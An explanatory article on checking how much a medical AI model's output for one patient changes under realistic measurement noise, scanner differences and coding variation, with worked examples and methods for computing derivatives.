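# Local sensitivity and perturbation checks for medical AI models before clinical use

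## What a local stability check measures

A local stability check measures how much a medical AI model's output for one patient changes when that patient's data change slightly. "Local" means that the result applies to this patient and may be quite different for another. Developers can run the check by computing the model's derivatives, feeding the model altered copies of the patient's data, or proving a limit on how far the output can move. The check is useful because medical measurements are noisy, and some of that noise carries through to the model's diagnosis or risk estimate.

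In a hypothetical example, a model predicts the probability that a woman waiting for an operation will need a blood transfusion. The hospital gives iron beforehand to anyone at 20% or more. Her fingerstick haemoglobin reading is 12.4 grams per decilitre (g/dL), the model estimates her risk at 19%, and she gets no iron. If the nurse had pricked another finger and read 12.0, the model would have estimated 22% and she would have got iron, even though only the drop of blood tested was different.

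A gap of 0.4 g/dL between two haemoglobin readings from the same person is ordinary. *What's in a number* explains that laboratory values vary because the body drifts around its set point and because assays are imprecise, so the same sample can give different results on the same instrument minutes apart. *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test* (Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) studies haemoglobin screening of blood donors, where a false low reading sends a healthy donor home and a false high one lets an anaemic donor give blood. Its simulations, loosely based on such donors, give a single reading an error with a standard deviation of 0.6 g/dL. Because each reading has its own error, the difference between two readings has twice the variance, and therefore a standard deviation of about 0.85 g/dL. This variation is present before any AI is involved. An AI model adds more inputs, each with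 its own noise, and a rule for combining them that the clinician usually cannot work out by eye.

### The terms, on one patient

Training sets a model's internal numbers from the records of past patients. The trained model is then a fixed function that takes an input, such as a patient's haemoglobin or age or the brightness of every pixel in a scan, and returns an output. A classifier returns a class or class probabilities, such as a 19% probability of transfusion, and a regressor returns a number, such as a blood pressure.

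Most classifiers compute a score first and convert it to a probability at the end. The score is the logit, $z$, and for a yes-or-no question the conversion is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

so that a logit of zero means 50%. The patient's 19% corresponds to a logit of −1.45.

The decision threshold is the output above which somebody acts. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes it as the probability at which a clinician or patient would opt for intervention, and it need not be 50%. Suppose that treating a patient who needs it brings a benefit $B$ and treating one who does not brings a loss $C$. At risk $p$, treatment is worthwhile on average when $pB > (1-p)C$, that is, when $p$ exceeds $C/(B+C)$. A threshold of 20% therefore suits a treatment whose benefit to patients who need it is four times the loss to those who do not. Pauker and Kassirer derived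 the best threshold for known risks and patient preferences in 1975, though *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that practice has generally not followed them. The threshold matters for stability because it determines which patients are close calls. The woman with a risk of 19% is a close call at a threshold of 20%, but not at 50%.

Her margin is the distance between her output and the threshold, which is one percentage point, or 0.06 on the logit scale, where the threshold is −1.39. Whether that margin is large depends on how fast the output changes as the inputs change. The gradient gives this rate for each input, calculated at this patient's values. If her logit in the invented model falls by 0.5 for each extra g/dL of haemoglobin, a reading 0.13 g/dL lower would take her to the threshold. That difference is about a fifth of one standard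 deviation of the measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about her true level, a second reading would put her over the threshold about 44 times in 100.

Now give the same model a patient at 5%. His logit responds to haemoglobin at the same rate, but his reading would have to fall by about 3.1 g/dL before the decision changed, more than five standard deviations. So neither the margin nor the gradient is enough alone. (The arithmetic is this easy because the invented model is a straight line on the logit scale. A neural network bends, and its gradient describes it only close to the patient's own input.)

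A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, such as replacing 12.4 with 12.0, made to see how the output responds. The procedure is the same for a regressor, but there is no logit, so the margin is in the units of the output. If the model estimates systolic blood pressure and the doctor treats above 140 mmHg, the margin is the distance in mmHg between the estimate and 140. If there is no cut-off, the check can only show how many mmHg the estimate moved, and someone has to decide how large a change is acceptable.

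### What the check needs

A local stability check needs only the trained model and one patient's input. It does not require the training data, new patients, or the true diagnosis.

Abe and Asai (2025), in *Towards a perturbation-based explanation for medical AI as differentiable programs*, sought a measure that works on a trained model however it was trained, requires no further data collection, and returns a value for each patient, where many measures return an average over a dataset. They argue that the usual ways of explaining a model assume a dataset that follows the target population. If it does not, the explanation may be biased, and outsiders who cannot inspect the dataset cannot tell. They propose using the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The paper offers a proof and an algorithm but no trial on a clinical model, so it supports the claim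 that such a measure can be computed but leaves open whether it helps clinicians.

A vendor may treat a model's training records as confidential or have no right to share them, so a hospital that buys the model may be unable to check whether they included patients like its own. The hospital can still take a current patient's data, change the haemoglobin value by a plausible amount and see how much the model's output changes, without waiting months for patient outcomes.

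Computing exact derivatives requires access to the trained model's internal numbers. Re-running the model on altered data requires only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, which may be all the access a buyer has. The check also needs an estimate of how noisy a haemoglobin reading is, which the model does not contain. This could come from the laboratory's own record of its analyser's imprecision. *What's in a number* recommends that laboratories monitor this imprecision anyway.

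### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

People use "stable", "robust" and "reliable" for several properties of a model, and they cite evidence for one property as evidence for another. To tell the properties apart, it helps to ask what changes and what the evaluator then compares.

| Property | What changes | What stays fixed | What one compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the output | The patient's input, slightly | The model | The model's outputs before and after |
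| Stability of an explanation | The patient's input, slightly | The model and the explanation method | The reasons given before and after |
| Stability under retraining | The model, fitted again | The patient's input | The outputs of the different fits |
| Accuracy | Nothing | The model and the input | The output and the truth about the patient |

A local stability check concerns the output. The neighbour that looks most like it is the explanation, since the perturbation can be identical.

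In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) show that a model's explanation can change even when its prediction does not. They trained several models, including a random forest that takes a vote among 100 decision trees, to detect early diabetes using a public dataset of 520 people. The random forest classified 99.4% of the test cases correctly. To explain single predictions, they used LIME, a method that runs the model on variants of the patient's data and fits a simple weighted formula to the outputs. The weights show which symptoms pushed the prediction towards diabetes and which pushed it away. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input for one patient and ran LIME again. The predicted class stayed the same, but the explanation changed markedly in content and in the size of its weights.

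The averages over test patients match the single-patient result. On the diabetes data, this noise changed LIME's weights by a total of 0.067 per patient on average. Qureshi and colleagues also applied SHAP, which divides the forest's output exactly into one contribution per input, and those contributions changed by a total of 0.0002. Since SHAP's contributions add up to the output (plus a constant), the output cannot have changed by more than 0.0002 on average. Almost all the change in LIME's weights therefore came from LIME, not the forest. LIME's formula was already a loose fit, differing from the forest's probability by about 0.21 on average.

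In another example, Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, gave one rule for a patient before the noise and a different one after it. The first rule includes "age at most 47.5" and the second includes "age above 58". An Anchors rule has to hold for the patient it explains, and noise of 0.01 cannot change a patient's age that much, so the printed pair probably contains an error.

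Qureshi and colleagues do not claim that their noise is clinically realistic. It can give a yes-or-no symptom, coded 0 or 1, a value such as 0.007, and it ignores the valid ranges of the measurements. The example therefore shows that an explanation can change while the output stays the same, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen with real repeat tests. A passed stability check does not give a clinician grounds to trust the reasons listed beside the prediction.

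Retraining is a different experiment because the patient's data stay fixed while the model changes. A developer fits the model again, on a resampled dataset or from a different random start, and checks whether the patient lands on the same side of the threshold. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures this as the share of pairs of fitted models that classify one person differently. *Minimum standards for evaluating machine-learned models of high-dimensional data* makes the same distinction for laboratory data, separating variation across replicate samples from variation in the model caused by noisy training data and random steps in training. A hospital with a single frozen copy of the model cannot observe the variation caused by training. Its copy may respond smoothly to every small change in the patient's haemoglobin even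 if half of the many equally good fits would recommend treating her and half would not.

A model can pass a local stability check and still be inaccurate, because the check doesn't compare predictions with the truth. A model that predicts a 5% risk for every patient passes any such check. More realistically, suppose the woman's true risk is 40%, and a different model predicts 10% under every plausible perturbation. That prediction is stable but on the wrong side of the threshold. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that what matters for her care is whether the predicted and true risks fall on the same side of the threshold, and how much she loses if they don't.

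### Where the check sits in research on robustness

Researchers mostly classify this kind of test under "robustness", a broad term. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) examined what authors mean by it. They screened 6,920 records, kept 274, and extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept. They identified eight concepts: input perturbations and alterations, missing data, label noise (errors in the diagnoses used for training), imbalanced data, feature selection and extraction, model specification and learning, external data and domain shift, and adversarial attacks.

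The local stability check belongs with input perturbations and alterations, which the review by Balendran and colleagues defines as changes that arise, generally by accident, during data acquisition, measurement, handling or pre-processing. Retraining falls under model specification and learning, and so, by the review's wording, does variability in interpreting a model. Accuracy at a new hospital comes under external data and domain shift. An adversarial attack also alters the input, but with the aim of changing the prediction, and Balendran and colleagues point out that patients and clinicians do not meet such inputs in ordinary care. The distinction is not sharp, though, because attackers and cautious buyers use much the same mathematics to search for the most damaging small change.

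Researchers studied input perturbation most, in 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data least, in 15 (3%). The kind of perturbation depends on the data. It may be Gaussian noise for continuous measurements, outliers for gene expression, or shifts, rotations, blur, brightness changes or JPEG compression for images. Images accounted for 167 of the combinations, omics (large-scale molecular data such as gene expression) for 105, features computed from images for 84, ordinary clinical data for 82, and physiological signals such as heart tracings for 41.

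Other concerns are more specific to one kind of data. Adversarial attacks made up 22% of the applications on images and 7% of those on physiological signals, while missing data made up 20% of those on clinical data. Feature selection and extraction accounted for 33% of the work on image-derived features. Input perturbation was among the most common concepts for every type of model, from linear regression to deep learning.

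The 27% is a share of combinations, so a paper that tested several models can count more than once. The database search dates from March 2023 and relied mainly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation". Balendran and colleagues acknowledge that searching for "stability" might have found different studies.

A study of input perturbation does not necessarily test the noise found in clinical data. *Everything is Varied* (2022) argued that machine learning had neglected variation within one person and its effect on robustness. *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters* later considered this variation for COVID-19 models based on blood counts, using earlier studies' measurements from healthy people sampled days or weeks apart.

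## Choosing the input changes to test and the output change to tolerate

Whether an input change is small depends on the input and its measurement error. In *Lactate point-of-care testing for acidosis*, Van Horssen, Schuurman and colleagues (2015) ran control samples repeatedly on a bedside analyser that reports both lactate and pH. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.08 mmol/L for lactate and about 0.007 for pH. Suppose a tester adds 0.1 to both values before entering them into a model. The analyser's error changes lactate by at least that much in about one repeat in five. For pH, the same change is roughly 14 standard deviations, so the model may be right to respond strongly to it.

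A perturbation therefore needs to represent something that could have changed the patient's record without any change in the patient. Besides assay error and biological variation, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists differences between manufacturers' equipment, the timing of a measurement, and the judgement of the clinician who makes it. Someone has already measured the size of many of these effects.

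### Repeat measurements of a blood test

Laboratories usually give an assay's repeat error as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated measurements divided by their mean. Multiplying it by the patient's value turns it back into units. With a CV of 5% and a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L,

$$\sigma = 0.05 \times 2.0 = 0.1 \text{ mmol/L}.$$

If the errors in a lactate reading of 2.0 mmol/L follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations, so the true level is probably between 1.8 and 2.2. This range includes the level at which treatment may change. *Drug-induced plasma discolouration mimicking icterus risks inappropriate withholding of critical lactate* notes that sepsis guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation once it exceeds 2 mmol/L. To imitate a second reading instead of the true level, the tester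 needs the standard deviation of the difference between two readings, which is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1 = 0.14$.

The 5% is only an example. Van Horssen and colleagues measured 1.1% on one bedside device and 5.5% on another, and *Method validation of a set of 12 GEM® Premier™ 4000* reports values below 3.8% on 12 hospital analysers.

A CV also applies only near the concentration where it was measured. The 5.5% comes from a control sample at about 6 mmol/L. Mentzoni, Skaugen and colleagues (2024), in *Precision and accuracy of four handheld blood lactate analyzers*, tested other handheld devices on one cyclist's blood and found an error of roughly 0.2 mmol/L at all levels from 0.9 to 4.9 mmol/L. That is 4% of a reading of 5, but 10% of a reading of 2 and 20% of a reading of 1. For a device with this error pattern, a percentage taken from a high control sample makes the perturbation too small at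 the lactate levels used to decide on sepsis.

*Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 months of quality-control records from 32 analysers in Malaysian clinics. The median coefficient of variation for creatinine was 3.5% at the low control level and 2.7% at the higher one, but a tenth of the analysers exceeded 6.1% at the low level. A hospital choosing how much to vary an input does better with its own analyser's record than with a published average.

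Ridzuan and colleagues also compared assay error with the fluctuation inside one person. For triglycerides the assay's CV was 1.7% and the person's was 19.8%. Independent sources combine as

$$CV_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{CV_{\text{assay}}^2 + CV_{\text{person}}^2},$$

so the assay adds almost nothing here. Which figure to use depends on the question. Re-running the same tube involves only the assay, while calling the patient back next week involves both. Multiplying the total by $1.96\sqrt{2}$ gives the reference change value, the difference between two results that noise alone would exceed only 5% of the time. It was 55% for triglycerides and about 14% for glucose. Beyond that size a perturbation looks less like noise and more like a change in the patient, to which the model perhaps ought to respond.

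Some devices consistently read too high or too low. In the comparison by van Horssen and colleagues, one bedside device read 5.3% below the laboratory analyser on average and the other 1.6% above it, so a laboratory result of 2.0 would become about 1.89 or 2.03. Repeating the test on the same device does not average out this error, so the tester should apply it as a fixed shift. One of the devices that Mentzoni and colleagues tested read 42% above their reference, probably because it measures lactate only in plasma. The hospital should correct that mismatch before anyone checks the model for stability.

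### Scanners and positioning

Position is the simplest image variation to describe. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tests a radiotherapy planning model with shifts of 3–5 mm and rotations of 2–5 degrees, which approximate the error that remains after staff position the patient.

It is harder to choose changes that represent differences between scanners. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) pairs each alteration of a CT image with a physical cause, such as blur with the scanner's sharpness and added noise with its detector, but the cause alone doesn't determine how much blur to add. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) searches for the strength at which the altered image reaches a target image-similarity score. This makes the amounts of blur and noise comparable, but a given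 score may not match the difference between any two real scanners.

Another common choice is to limit how much each pixel can change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) lets every pixel change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and repeats the work at 8/255, a usual value in benchmarks of everyday photographs. Such a limit is a poor description of what a new scanner would change. It allows speckle patterns that no scanner would make, with neighbouring pixels changing in opposite directions, and it excludes a uniform brightening by 10 levels out of 255, which a different light source might well cause. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) points out that real imaging noise is not Gaussian, unlike the random noise that developers usually add.

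In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 480 regions of stained tissue on five scanners. Colour, contrast and texture varied between scanners. They compared a model's outlines of the tissue types across scanners, using a score on which 100 means identical outlines. The score averaged 84.9, and was 75.6 for the worst pair of scanners, even though the model's training had included images with added blur and Gaussian noise. Training it on altered colours as well raised the average to between 86.8 and 88.5. No model was trained without the noise, so the noise's effect is unknown, but it clearly did not stop the outlines from varying between scanners.

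Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, predicted a lung cancer mutation from slides of the same specimens scanned on six scanners, using five foundation models (large pretrained models) to process the images. The standard deviation of the classifier's logit across scanners averaged 32–45% of its mean. This ratio is hard to interpret because a specimen with a predicted probability near 50% has a mean logit near zero, which can make the percentage enormous. The result shows that the scanner affects the classifier's output, but not how many decisions it would change.

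Where real pairs of inputs exist, the tester can use them instead of inventing a perturbation. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* compares an AI's readings of two photographs of the same patient from the same visit. The AI assigned both photographs the same class in 79% of patients. In 23 of 920 patients (2.5%), it classed one photograph as normal and the other as precancer or worse. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), most slides received the same grade on three scanners, and the differences were mostly of one grade.

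### Rounding, units, codes and gaps

The number of decimal places recorded determines the exact range of the rounding error. A lactate recorded as 2.0 may have been anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which is a small error compared with the assay's. But if a record keeps creatinine to one decimal place in mg/dL, a value of 1.2 could be anything from 1.15 to 1.25, or about 4% either way. The standard deviation of that rounding error is about 2.4%, close to the assay imprecision that Ridzuan and colleagues measured.

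A correct unit conversion changes a value only by rounding, but an incorrect one introduces a large error, which a range check catches more directly than a stability check. In *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, Wu, E and Chen (2026) list mixing Fahrenheit and Celsius among the faults their tests could reveal. Their framework alters a patient's record, excludes any altered value outside physiological limits, and checks whether the output changes as clinical knowledge predicts. In a pilot on heart disease data, they deliberately reversed the sign of every blood pressure and retrained the models. The models ranked patients almost as well as before, but the limits excluded all 61 test patients because blood pressure cannot be negative.

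Differences in coding have no standard deviation, so the tester perturbs the input by substituting one system's code for another's. For example, one hospital's system may record a patient as an ex-smoker and another's as "smoker: no". The tester should also include the translations that happen when records move between the two systems. Inputs with identical labels can differ too. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, warn that a model trained on one laboratory method may do worse on another even when the test's name and unit are the same.

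A missing value can carry information about the patient, so deleting an entry to test how a model handles missing data can produce an unrealistic record. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses 39 blood measurements that laboratories rarely make all at once, and notes that the pattern of gaps may reflect the clinical situation. For example, a missing lactate may mean that nobody suspected sepsis, so a hospital would seldom produce a record without one for a patient in septic shock. A fairer test imitates accidental gaps, such as those caused by a lost sample, and fills them with the method the model uses in practice.

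When laboratories may disagree about an entry, the size of the perturbation is the probability that they do. *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (Dantone, Lacsamana and colleagues, 2026) collects published agreement rates for breast cancer. In one study, local and central laboratories agreed on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors in 90–93% of cases, and on progesterone receptors in 84–90%.

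### Changing several inputs together

A step of 0.1 means different things for lactate and pH, so a test that changes several inputs needs a common scale. Dividing each change by that input's measurement error provides one:

$$u_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to input $i$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its error. A value of 1 is then an ordinary error for any input.

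Developers, including Wu and colleagues, often divide each input by its spread between patients instead, because this helps with training. Lactate had a spread of 3.2 mmol/L between patients in the samples that van Horssen and colleagues tested, so a step of 0.1 on that scale is 0.32 mmol/L, three times the assay error in the example above. The perturbation would be far too large for an input that varies widely between patients but that laboratories measure precisely.

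Errors can also be linked. Suppose that one standard deviation of error in the first input changes a model's logit by $a$, that the same error in the second changes it by $b$, and that the errors have correlation $\rho$. If the model is a straight line on the logit scale, the standard deviation of the logit is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2\rho ab}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and independent errors, this is 1.41. A correlation of 0.8 raises it to 1.90, or lowers it to 0.63 if the inputs move the output in opposite directions ($b = -1$). Treating correlated errors as independent can therefore understate or overstate how much the model's output varies.

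Changing several inputs together realistically requires knowing how their errors are correlated, which may differ from how patients' values are correlated. Intravenous fluid that dilutes a blood sample lowers both haemoglobin and albumin, while faults in two separate reagents may be unrelated. Inputs calculated from others, such as body mass index, need recalculating after each change.

*Effect of blood pressure and total cholesterol measurement on risk prediction* compares measurements of 307 people at a screening programme and later at a trial centre. Blood pressure and cholesterol were both higher at the screening programme, and both raise the heart risk score, so a test that changed one at a time would miss their combined effect. Taking every measurement twice avoids having to guess how the errors are correlated. In *Repeatability of Blood Gas Parameters*, clinicians drew two blood samples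 from each stable patient, one immediately after the other. The differences within each pair preserve any correlation between the errors.

### Setting the tolerance before the test

The tester also has to decide how much the output may change, and should do so before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to choose a tolerance that the model meets.

For a classifier that triggers an action, the natural tolerance is to let the output move as long as it stays on the same side of the decision threshold. A fixed allowance in probability is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues set one of 0.05 in advance for input changes that should not affect the prediction. For the woman with a 19% risk of transfusion, that would allow any output from 14% to 24%, even though she would get iron at one end of that range and not at the other. The model would also fail the check if a patient's output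 moved from 50% to 56%, even though he would get iron either way.

For a regression model with no cut-off, the tolerance has to be based on the size of change clinicians would act on. Measurement error can inform the choice. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* predicts how much treatment will change a patient's ankle movement, and reports a test-retest error of about 8 degrees for that movement. If a perturbation shifts the prediction by 2 degrees, the difference is too small for an examiner to detect reliably. But a shift of 8 degrees is not automatically acceptable, because a smaller change may matter to a surgeon.

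*Accuracy of a point-of-care blood lactate measurement device in a prehospital setting* shows what can happen when the tolerance is based on the device's known error. An earlier study had allowed a difference of 0.3 mmol/L between two methods, but found that the portable device read systematically low. The later study therefore allowed 1.8 mmol/L when it calculated its sample size. Its medium-risk group runs from 2.0 to 3.9 mmol/L, so a difference of that size could move a patient across almost the entire group.

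### Two tests built on measured variation

In *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier*, Hinestrosa, Sears and colleagues (2023) tested ExoVita, a test for early pancreatic cancer based on seven proteins from particles that cells release into the blood. For each protein, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) within each patient and averaged it over all patients. They then made 100 altered copies of the training data, which came from 105 people with cancer and 545 without. In each copy, they changed 68% of the values by up to one CV and the rest by one to two CVs.

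| Measure | Original data | Mean of 100 altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (1 = perfect ranking) | 0.971 | 0.967 |
| Sensitivity (cancers detected) | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Specificity (people without cancer cleared) | 91.0% | 89.4% |

The fall in specificity amounts to about nine more false alarms among the 545. The test was fairly mild, though, because it used the patients whose data had trained the model and never changed a value by more than two CVs. Normally distributed changes would exceed that limit about 5% of the time.

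Dantone and colleagues tested Ataraxis Breast RISK, which uses a tumour slide and clinical data to estimate the risk that breast cancer will return. It classifies patients as high or low risk at a threshold of 10%. They set the chance of each categorical change at 10%, because published disagreement rates mostly ranged from 5% to 15%. In each of 100 rounds, tumour and lymph node stage could each move one step, positive receptor results could turn negative, and the labels for ductal and lobular cancer could each flip. They also added an error to age with a standard deviation of one year. Across 160 patients, the risk category matched the original 90.0% of the time on average, and the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores agree perfectly, was 0.85. When two laboratories scanned the same slides on different scanners, agreement was 94.7%.

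Their plan required at least 90% agreement and a correlation of 0.90, but only for repeat runs by the same operator and by different operators. The perturbation test was a secondary analysis, and its correlation of 0.85 would have missed the second requirement. However, the perturbation was harsh. For a patient with six or seven inputs that could change, about half of the altered records would contain at least one changed category. Some would also be odd, because the ductal and lobular labels flipped independently. A ductal tumour could become both or neither, whereas when pathologists disagree, one usually calls the tumour ductal and the other calls it lobular.

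Dantone and colleagues point out that receptor results change mostly in borderline cases, and conclude that their test probably overestimates the effect. That may be true on average, but not for every patient. The check is needed for patients with barely positive tumours, because their chance of a changed result may be much more than 10%. For strongly positive tumours, the chance is much less than 10%.

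Both tests report averages over a cohort, and an average agreement of 90% can arise in different ways. Every patient might change category in 10 of the 100 rounds, or 16 of the 160 patients might change in every round while the other 144 never do. With ExoVita, new false alarms can also offset ones that disappear, so specificity may barely change even when many individual results do. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* has a similar limit because each site screened different women. Only one of four algorithms ranked women significantly better on one manufacturer's machines than on another's, but the comparison cannot show whether one woman's score would change between machines.

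A per-patient version would need little extra computing, because both teams had already run the model on 100 altered copies of every patient's data. Grouping those outputs by patient gives each person a flip rate, the share of altered copies in which the decision changes. It would take more work to set a perturbation size for each patient, based on the concentration of her proteins or on how close her receptor result was to the cut-off.

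### Writing the choices down

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose that developers write down which input changes they will test and how much output change they will tolerate before testing begins. They reviewed more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33%, was consistent performance across several datasets. They consider this evidence weak because the differences between the datasets are generally unknown.

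Xian and colleagues propose a "robustness specification" that lists the problems that matter most for one task. Each entry pairs something that could degrade the input with the performance measure to protect. For a hypothetical MRI report-writing assistant, the list includes scanners from the top four vendors, variation in contrast, cropping and resolution, and common imaging artefacts. The specification also allows the assistant to refuse if the image is too poor. Xian and colleagues contrast this approach with tests that search everywhere within a mathematical distance of the input, which may include images that no hospital would produce. They want professional communities to endorse the specifications and regulators to draw on them.

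The proposal is a commentary and does not test whether specifications catch more failures. Its example entries also lack numbers. To turn "resolution" into a test, somebody must specify which resolutions to try and how much the report may change. For the invented transfusion model, a usable entry might specify fingerstick haemoglobin, a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.6 g/dL, matching updates to any values calculated from haemoglobin, and no change in the advice about iron for any reading within one standard deviation. The model would fail this test for the woman at 12.4 g/dL and pass it for the man at 5% risk. A list of anticipated problems will still miss unanticipated ones, which is a reason to keep some of the broader searches. Xian and colleagues accept that the two kinds of test can coexist.

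## Calculating one patient's sensitivity from the model's derivatives

A tester who knows the size of the errors in a patient's inputs can use the model's derivatives (the rates that make up the gradient) to quickly estimate how far those errors move the output. If a model's logit rises by 1.1 for each extra mmol/L of lactate, an error of 0.1 mmol/L moves the logit by about 0.11.

Abe and Asai see the Jacobian as a first step towards what they call a perturbation-based explanation. Such an explanation should work on any trained model, without further data and for one patient at a time. It should also measure how stable the output is under hypothetical changes to the inputs, and cover interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The Jacobian does all of this except cover interactions.

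### From layers to a Jacobian

A neural network passes the patient's data through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds up the results, and applies an activation function, a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than straight lines. Abe and Asai prove that if a computer can calculate the derivatives of every layer's activation function at any point, it can calculate the Jacobian of the whole network for any patient.

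The proof rests on the chain rule, by which rates multiply. If lactate moves a value inside the network by 0.5 per mmol/L, and that value moves the output by 2 per unit, then lactate moves the output by 1 per mmol/L along that path. When layers contain many values, the rates form matrices, and the Jacobian is their product:

$$J = D_K W_K \cdots D_3 W_3 \, D_2 W_2.$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $D_l$ holds the derivatives of its activation function at this patient's values. The numbering starts at 2 because layer 1 is the input. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), which applies control theory to neural networks, derives the same product of weights and activation derivatives.

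The algorithm builds the product from right to left as the model runs:

1. Start with the patient's input and an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At this point each input changes one-for-one with itself and not at all with the others.
2. Multiply the current values by the next layer's weights, and apply the activation function to get the layer's output.
3. Multiply the current matrix by the same weights, and then by the activation function's derivatives.
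4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. After the last one, the matrix is the Jacobian.

A tiny invented network shows the steps. It takes a lactate of 2 and a creatinine of 1 (creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function). Its middle layer has two nodes, which compute $0.5L + C$ and $L - 3C$ and apply ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the first node plus twice the second. For this patient the nodes compute 2 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 2. Meanwhile the matrix goes through these stages:

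$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\1&-3\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row becomes zero at the third stage because ReLU's derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The output therefore rises by 0.5 per unit of lactate and by 1 per unit of creatinine, as long as the second node stays off.

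The paper contains no experiments on any model, medical or otherwise. Abe and Asai acknowledge that their theorem resembles a well-known property that backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, already uses. Their version is more general because it allows activation functions that combine several nodes, such as softmax, which turns the logits of several classes into probabilities. They leave open how to extract each activation function's derivative from a trained model.

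A tester would probably use automatic differentiation, which most deep-learning software already includes. It applies the chain rule to every elementary operation as a program runs. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that the method also handles programs with branches and loops, so the model need not be a simple stack of layers. Training uses it to find how the error changes with the weights. For a stability check, the tester holds the weights fixed and computes the derivatives with respect to the patient's input.

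### What the calculation costs

There are three ways to get the same table of rates, and their costs differ enormously for large inputs.

| Method | Work required | Access to the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | One run, plus one for each input | Inputs and outputs only | The answer depends on the step size |
| Forward differentiation | One pass, carrying one column per input | Internal calculations | The arithmetic grows with the number of inputs |
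| Reverse differentiation | One run, then one backward pass per output | Internal calculations | It has to store values from every layer |

With finite differences, the tester runs the model on the original data, changes one input slightly, runs it again and divides the change in output by the change in input. Doing this for all $m$ inputs takes $m+1$ runs, so a model with 20 laboratory values needs only 21 runs, while one that reads a greyscale scan of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,177.

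A step that is too large or too small can give the wrong sensitivity. The woman with a haemoglobin of 12.4 g/dL has a 19% risk of transfusion, and her logit changes by 0.5 per g/dL. At exactly her values, her risk rises at a rate of 7.7 percentage points per g/dL of haemoglobin lost. A step of 1 g/dL gives 8.9 instead, because the curve steepens as haemoglobin falls. Very small steps also cause errors, because computers store numbers to limited precision and the difference is lost to rounding. A vendor's screen can make this much worse. If it shows whole percentages, a step of 0.05 g/dL leaves the display at 19% and the model looks insensitive, while a step of 0.1 g/dL changes it to 20% and suggests a rate of 10 points per g/dL.

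A central difference, which compares a step up with a step down, largely cancels the error from curvature. With steps of 1 g/dL it gives 7.7 points for this woman. The whole gradient then takes $2m$ runs instead of $m+1$. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, recommend finite differences mainly for checking that a gradient is programmed correctly and for black-box functions with few inputs. Many laboratory-based risk scores are such functions.

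Abe and Asai's forward algorithm evaluates the model in one pass, which they argue will make it more efficient than finite differences. But that pass carries a matrix with $m$ columns, so the arithmetic still grows with $m$. Blondel and Roulet count the same work as one pass per input. For the 224-by-224 scan, the matrix has 50,176 columns, and at a layer with 100,000 nodes it would contain about 5 billion numbers and take up 20 gigabytes. The forward method's real advantages over finite differences are that it is exact to the computer's precision and doesn't require choosing a step size.

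Reverse differentiation works backwards from one output to the inputs and computes a whole row of the Jacobian at once. A yes-or-no classifier has a single logit, so one backward pass gives the rates for all 50,176 pixels. A five-class model needs five passes. According to Baydin and colleagues, the method takes less than six times as much computation per output as running the model, and typically two to three times as much. It has to store intermediate values from the forward run, which can take a lot of memory in a deep network. Software can reduce this by storing only some of the values and recalculating the rest.

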